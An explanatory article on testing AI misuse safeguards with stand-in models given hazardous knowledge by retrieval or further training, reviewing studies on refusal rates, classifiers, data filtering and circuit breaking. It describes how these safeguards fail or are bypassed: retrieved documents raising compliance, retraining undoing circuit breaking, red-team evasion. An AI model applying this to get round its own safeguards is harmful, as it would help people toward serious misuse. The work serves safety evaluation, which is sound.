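# Testing AI misuse safeguards with retrieved or trained-in hazardous knowledge

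## Why safeguards are tested on stand-in models

Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a language model to help them cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. The AI developer trains the model to decline such requests and runs separate programs that check users' messages and the model's answers. Developers test these safeguards by attacking them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a test in which staff try to misuse the company's own model, without doing real harm, to see how far they get. If they fail, an outsider will probably fail too, though an outsider may try much harder. The same exercise on a model without safeguards shows whether the model could do serious harm in the first place.

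A developer wants to know whether its safeguards will hold for its next model, early enough to build better ones. The next model will probably know more about dangerous subjects. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on chemistry and biology. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family, but resistance to an automated attacker that persisted over several turns improved in only some of them. Developers therefore can't assume that safeguards improve along with the model.

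A developer can build a stand-in model by giving a current model some of the dangerous knowledge that a later, more capable model (the successor) might have. The developer then tests the safeguards on the stand-in to predict how the successor would behave behind them. The knowledge can be added as documents that the model reads when it answers, or trained into the model. These two methods change different things and may not give the same forecast.

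### Why ignorance looks like safety

Suppose a model's refusals fail and it tries to help with a dangerous request, but it knows little about the subject, so its answer is vague or wrong. A grader marks the answer as harmless, and the safeguards appear to have worked even though they did nothing.

Some measures of a model's danger depend on how much it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for evaluating open models, estimates danger by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by a proxy for its knowledge, so a model that knows little is rated nearly harmless however willing it is. That is a reasonable estimate of the model's danger today, but a bad guide to how well its safeguards work.

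It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent scores as safe because it refuses harmful tasks or because it fails at them. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a safety score from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, as one minus the share of each task that the agent completed. AgentHarm also records refusals, but this score leaves them out, so an agent that declines a task can score the same as one that tries and fails. Of 18 models from 2024 and 2025, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest safety score, at 0.89. It also had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at 30.4%. Low ability doesn't guarantee a high safety score, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA, at 28.0%, and scored only 0.35 for safety. Wang and colleagues do not claim that Llama was safe because it was incompetent,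 and the safety score alone is not enough to establish whether it was.

In measurement theory, a test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats whether a test does this as the basic question for AI evaluation. A refusal test lacks construct validity if a model can pass it by not knowing the answer.

Counting a model's refusals directly is useful even when the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that such a model may be safe to release with weak refusals, but that its developer should treat them as a warning about later models. They turned questions from a chemistry benchmark into open requests, kept the 39 that a filtering model rated unsafe, and gave them to four leading models of the time. GPT-4o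 complied with about half, and the other three with 10–15%. Even a developer who judged that all four lacked dangerous capabilities would have had reason to strengthen GPT-4o's refusals before releasing a more capable model. These models have long been superseded, but the reasoning still applies.

Counting refusals from a model that lacks hazardous knowledge doesn't show whether it would refuse as often if it had that knowledge. Such a model also can't properly test a classifier that checks answers, because its answers contain nothing harmful to catch. A stand-in model is meant to make both tests possible.

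### The safeguards that a request meets

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier, which is a separate model, checks each user request before it reaches the assistant and can block it. If the request gets through, the assistant may still decline it because of refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. If the assistant answers, another classifier checks the answer before the user sees it.

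That last check can be an output classifier in the strict sense, which judges the answer alone, or an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that led to it. The difference matters because a list of temperatures and times may look harmless until one sees what the user wanted it for. Clymer and colleagues call a model that reads both texts an "output classifier", so theirs is an exchange classifier in the terms used here. A developer can also use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text.

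The hypothetical developer also checks users' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of successful attacks and retrains its models every day on the attacks it finds. These measures depend more on what users do than on what the model knows, so a stand-in test is better suited to refusal training and the classifiers. The tester should record results for these two separately, because a refusal and a blocked request can look alike from the outside. Jin and colleagues separate them in their scores because the filtering around a model can change how dangerous it appears compared with others.

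### Two ways of adding knowledge

Retrieved knowledge is information that a model reads in documents placed in its context, which is the text it is given when it answers. As a harmless example, a model that has never come across a certain rare disease of pear trees guesses when asked how the disease spreads. If a tester includes a paper on the disease with the question, the model answers from the paper, but it goes back to guessing when the paper is removed.

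The tester can also train the model further on many papers about the disease until it answers correctly without any reference text. The model then has parametric knowledge, which is information stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is available in every conversation, including those that don't mention pears.

Two tests show whether each method has worked. A closed-book test gives the model only the questions, and an open-book test gives it the same questions with a passage that contains the answer. The original model should pass only the open-book test, while the trained model should pass both. If the original model fails the open-book test, it can't use what it reads, so giving it documents won't make it resemble a successor that understands the subject.

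Further training on almost any text might weaken a model's refusals, so if a model refuses less after being trained on hazardous biology, a tester can't tell whether the biology or the training itself is responsible. Testers can check this with a benign-training control, a copy of the original model trained for just as long on harmless text, such as papers about pears. If the control loses as many refusals as the model with hazardous knowledge, the knowledge probably isn't the cause.

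### Measuring knowledge without asking for it

Testers need to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has, but they cannot safely publish questions on how to make a weapon. They usually use a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled with academics and technical consultants and describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is close to it or is one component of it. The team removed sensitive and export-controlled material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, and a model that guesses will get about a quarter of them right.

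Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions that the chemistry part doesn't test whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation, or whether it could use its knowledge in a task with several steps. WMDP can therefore confirm that a stand-in has acquired knowledge, but not that it has become as capable as a successor, and it doesn't test the safeguards.

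WMDP-Bio is also more informative when the starting model knows little about the subject. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models score between 78.1% and 86.4% on the benchmark, which leaves little room for added knowledge to raise their scores. Two models near the top could differ a good deal in expertise that the questions don't test.

Refusals rarely affect the multiple-choice scores. One of the four models refused 0.6% of the biology questions, and the others refused none. On open-ended tasks, a refusal hides what the model could have done, so developers use a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. Bowen and colleagues point out that ordinary training may not produce such a model at any stage, because developers can train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case someone has to make one specially.

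A stand-in test also needs a helpful-only version of the model, which has no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer that gets past the safeguards from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only version would give. If that version has nothing useful to offer, 0 and 1 describe the same level of help and the grade means very little. A tester who adds knowledge should therefore check that the helpful-only version can use it before measuring how much of it gets past the safeguards.

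### What a safeguard test has to support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) base their *Safety case template for frontier AI* on inability, the claim that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. That argument fails once a model knows enough to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues start with such a model, an assistant that would give meaningful help with misuse if it had no safeguards.

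Their developer hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, and records how long its members need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer then estimates how much this delay would hinder a novice. Let *r* be the number of requests, *Q* the number that a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the total time spent evading safeguards to get those *r* answers. Then

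$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>pre</sub> is the chance of success after a given time with the helpful-only assistant, and *p*<sub>post</sub> the chance with the safeguarded one. To take invented numbers, 100 requests at ten a day would occupy ten days. If evasion costs another 40, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and fewer people will persist that long. The developer combines the result with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would keep at it and how much damage a success would do.

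The evidence must support the claim that the evaluations "conservatively bound the level of risk forecasted one month into the future". Conservative here means erring on the side of caution, for instance by using a red team more skilled than the novices it represents. The one-month period is arbitrary and represents the time a developer needs to notice and correct a problem. In one simulation with example values, risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards had failed completely.

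The one-month bound also assumes that the model stays the same. If a new model arrives during the period the bound covers, its added knowledge can raise *p*<sub>pre</sub>, and the time needed to evade the same safeguards can change because they now surround a different model. The red team measured its earlier figures on the old model. By testing a stand-in with more knowledge behind the safeguards, it can get new figures for *E(r)* before the new model exists.

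Testing safeguards on a stand-in only works if the stand-in resembles the successor in the respects that affect the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of inference, from a claim about one object to a claim about a similar one, substitution, and they require a separate justification for the similarity. If the safeguards fail more easily on the stand-in than they will on the successor, the developer spends too much on them. The opposite error is worse because the developer releases the successor with false confidence.

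### Predictive validity

The two methods are judged by their predictive validity, meaning how closely a test result on the stand-in matches what the successor later does. Establishing that match requires a comparison over time, so even close agreement between two tests of the same present model isn't enough.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to the related problem of using safe tasks to predict how much AI would help people with dangerous ones. They propose a minimum correlation of 0.25 between results on the safe and the dangerous tasks. That is a low bar, since such a correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Elsewhere they ask for a safe task to explain more than 25% of the variation in similar tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. They also suggest using a new model's benchmark scores to forecast how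 much it would help people, with a formula fitted to experiments on older models.

Safeguard tests need more than a correlation between the stand-in's failure rate and the successor's. If a stand-in always showed a tenth of the successor's failures, the correlation would be perfect and the stand-in could correctly rank one safeguard above another, but a developer who took its failure rate at face value would underestimate the danger tenfold. To bound the risk, the developer needs a stand-in whose failure rate matches the successor's, or at least needs to know whether it is too high or too low.

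To measure predictive validity directly, a developer would build one stand-in with documents and another by training, attack the safeguards around both, and repeat the same attacks on the successor when it arrives. No published study appears to have done this, so the case for either method has to rest on indirect evidence: how each one works, experiments on present models, and the record of models that did turn out larger or more capable.

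## How each method changes the path from request to answer

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the input classifier passes the request, the model complies, the answer is both correct and harmful, and the output classifier passes it. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances of these four events, the chance that the system releases a harmful answer is

$$p = a \times b \times c \times d$$

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, so *b* is the model's compliance rate on requests that got past the input classifier, not on all requests. The difference matters because safeguards tend to catch the same requests. Suppose half of the requests are blunt and half are disguised. The classifier blocks every blunt one and passes every disguised one, while the model refuses every blunt one and complies with 40% of the disguised ones. Then *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4, and 20% of requests get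 an answer. A tester who measured compliance over all requests would find 0.2, multiply it by 0.5 and wrongly report 10%.

If the developer uses an exchange classifier, *d* is the chance that it passes the request and answer together. A developer can run an activation probe before the model answers, in which case the probe's blocks count towards *a*, or while the model is answering, in which case they count towards *d*.

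When a model knows little, the tester has very few answers with which to measure *d*. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, the input classifier passes 500, the model complies with 100 of those, and only ten of its answers are correct and harmful. The tester then has to judge the output classifier on those ten answers. A stand-in is meant to raise *c*, but both ways of raising it can also change the other three chances.

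### How a model uses documents and weights

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) describes the usual way of giving a model documents. A search program called a retriever picks the few documents in a collection that best match the request. The system adds these documents to the request with an instruction, such as to use only them, and the model answers from the combined text.

Knowledge in the weights takes another route. A language model processes text in layers, most of which contain attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each place separately. Interpretability researchers think the feed-forward networks hold most of the facts that a model has learned. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, write the output of one such network as

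$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_j \sigma(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

where *x* is the list of numbers that represents the current word or part of a word, each *k<sub>j</sub>* is a pattern learned in training, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is what the network adds to the computation when *x* matches that pattern. The function σ turns the closeness of the match into a weight. A stored fact can therefore come up whenever the text matches the right patterns, without any document.

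Models use a small number of specialised attention heads to copy from documents. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on long contexts, describes these "retrieval heads", which usually make up less than 5% of a model's heads. As the model writes a word in its answer, they attend to the same word's earlier occurrence in the context. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports differences between the internal circuits a model uses to answer from memory and those it uses to answer from context.

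Sometimes the document and the weights disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with a wrong one, and asked again. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They measured how often this happened with the memorisation ratio,

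$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share in which it gives the substitute. They tested T5, an older family of Google models. On questions from the training set, or with answers that appeared there, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

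Models may have kept to their stored answers partly because the false passages were clumsily edited. If someone changes the capital of the United States to London but leaves in the Washington Monument, the passage no longer makes sense. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write coherent false passages instead. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was only 8.9% when it was given two passages that contradicted its stored answer and none that supported it. With one passage on each side, the ratio was 65.4%. GPT-4 mostly followed the documents when they agreed with each other, and leaned towards its stored answer when they did not.

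Newer models' answers also depend on the tester's instructions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before trivia questions, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time, or 84.0% if the model had first answered the question on its own. In a smaller test, he told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, and it followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that GPT-5.2 was much worse at ignoring a document. On questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The two experiments used different models, texts and instructions, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Jeripity Venkata's study is also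 the work of one independent researcher, and its questions are mostly about topics such as films and books, so the exact rates may not carry over to biology or chemistry.

A tester who builds a stand-in from documents therefore has to choose the instruction carefully. Suppose the model has learned the wrong answer about how a pear disease spreads, and the document gives the right one. Whether the stand-in answers correctly may depend on whether the tester asks it to rely on the document, asks it to rely on its own knowledge, or doesn't specify. This choice wouldn't arise with the successor, because it would have no document.

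### Where each method is likely to go wrong

Training doesn't change the user's request, so the input classifier should pass as many requests to a trained stand-in as to the successor, provided that people send both the same requests. Adding documents also makes no difference if the classifier reads only the user's message. If it reads the whole context, a document on a dangerous subject may trigger it, and the system will block requests that would have reached a successor that needs no document. The forecast would then be too optimistic. A long context could also make the classifier miss a short request among pages of ordinary science, but this seems less likely when the tester has picked the documents for being hazardous.

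At the next step, both methods probably make the model comply more than the successor would, so they overstate the risk. Most of the models that An and colleagues tested gave more unsafe answers with documents than without. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) compared models that fetched a web page while handling a harmful request with models that had the same page pasted into the prompt. On average, the models that fetched the page gave more harmful answers, so a tester who only wants to add knowledge should probably paste the text in. Documents can also make models refuse too much, as in work that Nawal and colleagues cite on retrieved text.

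A tester using a trained stand-in can tell from the benign-training control how much of the extra compliance to discount. If the original model complies with 20% of the requests that reach it, the control with 50% and the stand-in with 60%, then 30 of the 40 percentage points of increase also appear in the control, and the tester has no reason to expect those 30 points in the successor.

Documents give the stand-in an advantage on the questions they cover, because it can read facts that a successor would sometimes fail to recall. On other questions, the stand-in is no better than the present model and may be worse. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions to which it had stored answers, and gave it one irrelevant passage with each. It gave the stored answer in only 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%. A poor retriever could therefore make a stand-in appear less knowledgeable than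 the model it was built from.

Even relevant documents don't guarantee a correct answer. *KScope* (2025) reports that supporting text made answers more consistently correct across every dataset and model tested, but sometimes confused small models into guessing. Documents can also contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such cases and found that the models still handle these conflicts badly. A tester who supplies a dozen papers on a disputed point may be measuring how well the model resolves the dispute.

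The harmful part of an answer also doesn't necessarily come from the document in the context. An and colleagues found that models often added their own knowledge after being told to use only the documents, and Nawal and colleagues attribute the harmful content in their experiments to the model rather than the page. So if a stand-in complies more often and gives more harmful answers, it may be revealing what it already knew. A tester can check this by running the same requests with harmless documents on the same subject. If the answers are just as harmful in both runs, the added knowledge did not contribute to the harm.

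A trained stand-in is more likely to know too little. *SIEVE* (2026) notes that a model can learn from a few examples in its context, but usually needs a lot of data to learn the same thing in its weights. The paper's training method needs as few as three example queries, so this difference may shrink, though a scientific field contains far more to learn than one set of instructions. A stand-in trained in the ordinary way on a modest collection of papers will probably recall some facts well and miss others that the successor would know.

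The new facts may also contradict old ones. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that a model's weights can hold conflicting knowledge. After training on a paper that corrects an earlier mistake, a model might give the correction when a question is worded like the paper and the mistake when it is worded differently. A closed-book test should therefore include several differently worded questions about each fact.

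The last step, output classification, depends on how the answer is worded. A stand-in given retrieved documents will tend to quote them. If the developer trained the output classifier on technical writing about dangerous subjects, it may detect quoted passages more easily than the same facts in a model's own words. It would then stop more answers from the stand-in than from the successor. Quotation could also help an answer get through if the classifier treats dry academic prose as harmless. A trained stand-in has no documents to copy from when it answers, so its wording should be closer to the successor's, unless it has seen the same few papers so often in training that it reproduces them verbatim.

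Activation probes are a problem for both methods because each probe is trained to recognise patterns in one particular model's activations. Training the model changes its weights and therefore its activations, while documents don't change the weights but cause the model to use different circuits. A developer would normally fit a new probe to a successor, so a fair test would fit a new one to the stand-in too. Reusing the old probe would confuse whether a probe can work on a more knowledgeable model with whether this one still works after the model has changed.

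### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They match the predictions above, assuming an input classifier reads the documents unless the tester hides them from it.

| System | Input classifier passes (*a*) | Model complies (*b*) | Correct and harmful (*c*) | Output classifier passes (*d*) | Harmful answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
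| Successor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Stand-in with documents | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.18% |
| Trained stand-in | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Stand-in with documents hidden from the input classifier | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9% |

The successor differs from the present model only in what it knows, and it releases eight times as many harmful answers. The stand-in with documents shows less than a quarter of the successor's risk, mainly because the input classifier reacts to the documents. The trained stand-in shows one and a half times the successor's risk. It complies three times as often as the successor but knows only half as much, and these errors partly offset each other.

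Hiding the documents from the input classifier brings the forecast to 0.9%, close to the correct 0.8%, but only because two errors cancel. The stand-in complies twice as often as the successor, and the output classifier lets through half as large a share of its harmful answers. If the tester found a way to give the model documents without weakening its refusals, *b* would be the correct 0.2, but the forecast would fall to 0.45% and become much less accurate.

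The hidden-document test would also lead the developer to work on the wrong safeguard. Refusals would appear to let through twice as many requests as they will in the successor, and the output classifier would look twice as good, so the developer might spend months on refusal training and leave the classifier alone. A tester therefore has to report each step separately, along with the number of attempts that reached it. In 1,000 attempts on the stand-in with visible documents, about 36 would produce a correct and harmful answer for the output classifier to judge, compared with 120 on the trained stand-in.

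Testers can get the separate figures by letting every attempt run to the end and recording what each safeguard would have done. They can then calculate any of the conditional probabilities from the same attempts. This works for a fixed list of requests, but human red-teamers change their approach when something blocks them, so tests with people also need runs in which the safeguards actually block attempts.

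### What neither method simulates

A successor will probably reason better as well as know more. It may be able to combine facts from different fields, notice that a plan won't work, or fill a gap that no paper covers. Adding facts to a current model, through retrieval or training, does little to improve these abilities. So both kinds of stand-in will give fewer correct answers than the successor would to requests that call for judgement, even if they do well on factual questions. The successor might also use its reasoning to word answers in ways that neither a quoted page nor a recited fact would test.

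The successor may also use documents differently. In the old T5 experiments, larger models relied more on their weights, though that may not hold for present models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) finds that when the context contains informative text during training, a model learns less into its weights and relies more on context. A developer could therefore shift this balance by changing how it trains the successor. If the successor also has web search, it will be able to use retrieved documents and knowledge in its weights together, and a test with only one of these sources leaves out how they interact.

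The formula covers one request and one answer. A more capable successor may work on a task for hours without help, breaking it into parts, looking things up and trying again after a failure. The safeguards then need to check a lot of text from the model itself or its tools, and each part may look harmless. If a current model loses track of a long task, teaching it more biology won't fix that. Repeated attempts also make errors in the forecast more serious. If attempts were independent, 100 of them at the successor's rate of 0.8% per attempt would give a 55% chance of at least one harmful answer, compared with 16% at the 0.18% predicted from the stand-in with documents. Real attempts aren't independent, because people and agents learn from failures.

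Finally, the developer will give the successor new refusal training. If that training already exists, the tester can apply it to the present model before adding documents or after training in the knowledge. Training in the knowledge first is closer to the order in which developers usually build a model. But the same refusal training may work differently on a more capable model, and testers can't assume it will work better, since resistance to attack improved in only some of the model families in the record that Jin and colleagues compiled. In the worked example, the successor complied as often as the present model. Suppose instead that new training cut its compliance from 0.2 to 0.05. The successor would then release harmful answers in 0.2% of attempts, and the 0.18% from the stand-in with documents would look like an almost perfect estimate, even though that stand-in was wrong at all four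 steps.

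## Experiments that compare reading with training in the same models

To check the predictions above, a tester would want two models that differ only in their knowledge of a hazardous subject. The tester could take two copies of the model without that knowledge, give one the relevant documents and train the other on the subject, and see which copy came closer to the model that already had the knowledge.

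O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models like these in *Deep Ignorance*, but their aim was to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and retrain such models, and a developer can't put classifiers around a model that runs on somebody else's computer, so the team tried keeping hazardous biology out of the training data. Their filtered model can stand in for the present model, and their unfiltered model for a successor that knows more biology. The unfiltered model is a limited substitute for a successor because it is no larger than the filtered one and probably reasons no better, but nobody seems to have published a closer comparison.

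### Models that never learned the subject

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion added academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and questions with answers.

The team used another language model to list 6,178 terms from papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter worked the same way in the first phase. In the second, it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless, so it dropped only 4.96%.

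A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without the knowledge it is meant to test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all guessed the right answer to 405 of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, which left 868. They also ran a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The tester calculates how likely the model is to produce each answer, corrects for length, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

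| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, harder version | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models lost little general knowledge, and on the harder version of the test they did about as well as guessing. The filter had also removed biology practice questions, which alone might have explained the low scores. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents with hazardous biology removed. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

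### What further training restored

The team then tried to train the missing knowledge into the models. They used 24,453 research papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, including papers on which the test questions were based, so the material was highly relevant. Training covered the papers twice, for 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after one batch of text. A run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors. Earlier tests of comparable safeguards had used 3,000 steps or fewer. OpenAI reported extensive fine-tuning at about the same time as this work but didn't give the number of steps.

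EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the group that led the work, reports that every model's WMDP score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. The longer paper plots these results without printing the values, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The filtered models' lower scores fit the prediction that a trained stand-in will have too little knowledge.

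A likely reason is that the added papers came to less than 0.06% of the original training data. The strong filter had removed about 34 million documents from the first phase alone. Many of them probably contained little about hazardous biology, but the unfiltered model was still trained on text that covered the subject in far more places and phrasings. In models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, further training on the withheld data left no measurable gap, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

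O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get, because WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. That cost may stop an amateur, but a large developer building a stand-in could afford it. The shortfall is therefore better evidence about attackers with little data than about the best stand-in a developer could train.

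A rising score also doesn't prove that a model has learned the facts. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the papers with false information. One version was plausible, and the other was near nonsense about school-level cell biology. They mixed these texts into the last phase of training, hoping that false beliefs would make the models harder to teach, but the filtered models often scored higher on hazardous biology. The team suspects that the biology-like text had helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

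A tester who trains a stand-in could therefore also train a copy of the model on false papers about the hazardous subject, as a control in addition to the benign-training one. If the copy's WMDP score rises as much as the stand-in's, the stand-in may have learned little more than vocabulary.

### What reading restored

For the reading test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each. The models answered the questions closed-book, and then open-book with the abstract provided. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book test, but when given the abstracts they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

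The models read under ideal conditions, which EleutherAI compares to having a search tool that always finds the right page and returns nothing misleading or contradictory. The filtered models still did not quite catch up, perhaps because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. The wording of the test may also have contributed. The paper describes the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but Claude was instructed to write questions that also require solid background knowledge. If Claude did so, a model without that background would miss some.

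As a stand-in for a successor, though, the filtered model with abstracts should be compared with the unfiltered model without them, because a successor would answer from memory. The stand-in probably has too much knowledge by that comparison, as predicted. The unfiltered model answered only 43% of the WMDP multiple-choice questions correctly from memory, and it would have had to do far better on the new questions to match a model that could read the answers.

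It is harder to say how much better reading worked than training, because the team used WMDP questions to measure the effect of training and Claude's questions to measure the effect of reading. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on Claude's questions closed-book, open-book, and open-book after further training. It doesn't report the trained models' closed-book scores on those questions, which a direct comparison would need.

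### Why circuit breaking behaved differently

The team also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that leaves knowledge in the model and disrupts its use. The developer runs the model on hazardous and ordinary texts and looks at its activations in several layers. Then the developer trains small sets of additional weights so that the new activations, *h′*, relate to the original ones, *h*, as follows:

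$$h'(x)\approx h(x)\ \text{ for ordinary text,}\qquad h'(x)\cdot h(x)\approx 0\ \text{ for hazardous text}$$

In the second case, the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so the later layers no longer receive the information they need to continue sensibly. O'Brien and colleagues did this in six of the model's 32 layers. In a variant, they also disturbed the activations during training in ways meant to bring the hazardous answers back, to make the safeguard resistant to such disturbances.

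Circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model worked about as well as filtering. It lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering did slightly better on the harder version of the test.

Filtering gave little protection when the models could read the answers, because it had only removed the knowledge from their weights. Circuit breaking responds to what a model is processing, wherever it came from. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, the models often failed to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt.

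Further training had the opposite effect. When the team trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change. These general articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model hazardous biology, so it must have had the knowledge already. Circuit breaking makes a small correction to weights that still contain the facts, and any further training can disturb it. Training on the hazardous papers also brought the circuit-broken model back to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training.

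Every defence failed when the team combined further training with open-book access. This is expected from the separate results, since further training disables circuit breaking and reading supplies the knowledge that filtering removed.

### How the choice of stand-in can reverse a ranking

Two safeguards can rank in opposite order depending on whether a test trains hazardous papers into the protected models or gives the models documents to read. Suppose a developer is choosing between filtering and circuit breaking. If the developer tests by training, filtering will look better, because the filtered model learns slowly and the circuit-broken one recovers almost at once. If the developer provides documents instead, circuit breaking will look better.

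This reversal is partly an inference, because only the training test compared filtering alone with circuit breaking alone. In the reading test, the circuit-broken models had also been trained on filtered data. Filtering alone did so little against reading that circuit breaking probably provided most of the protection, but the experiment didn't show how well it would work alone. The team also found that the two methods together were at least roughly as resistant to further training as filtering alone, so a developer who can use both doesn't have to choose between them.

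A developer would normally train a successor model first and add circuit breaking afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model made in that order, using unfiltered data, and the safeguard worked until someone retrained the model. Users usually can't change the weights of a commercial model they reach through an interface, so for such a model the collapse after retraining reflects how the tester built the stand-in more than how well the safeguard will work on the successor. A tester who trains hazardous knowledge into a model should apply circuit breaking after that training, even if the model already had it, before judging the safeguard.

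Filtering presents a different difficulty because it works by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model. A tester who puts the knowledge back undoes the safeguard and can measure only how much effort that took. Testing with documents is still informative if the successor will have a search tool, because it shows that filtering won't stop the model from using what it finds.

### How far the result carries over

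The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no chat training, so they had no refusal behavior to lose. They answered multiple-choice questions rather than requests, and the tests included no input or output classifiers. Nearly everything the team measured therefore concerns *c* from the previous section, the chance that an answer is correct and harmful. Even circuit breaking worked in these tests by making answers wrong rather than by producing refusals. The experiment shows that safeguards can rank differently depending on how knowledge is added, but it doesn't show that this will happen with refusal training and classifiers.

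O'Brien and colleagues tested willingness to comply with harmful requests in a smaller experiment. They took two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from earlier research, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models by retraining them and by putting examples in the prompt, then had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests for compliance and quality. The filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better than the other, and was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. The team suggests that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but can't reliably remove a tendency such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which doesn't depend on exact facts.

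If they are right, a tester building a stand-in should also separate knowledge from willingness. Research papers mostly supply facts, but conversations in which an assistant helps with a harmful request also show the model how to comply. A stand-in trained on such conversations might answer more requests because it has become more willing to comply, which is unrelated to how much a successor knows. These two chat models were very small, and the team warns against assuming that the result extends to large ones.

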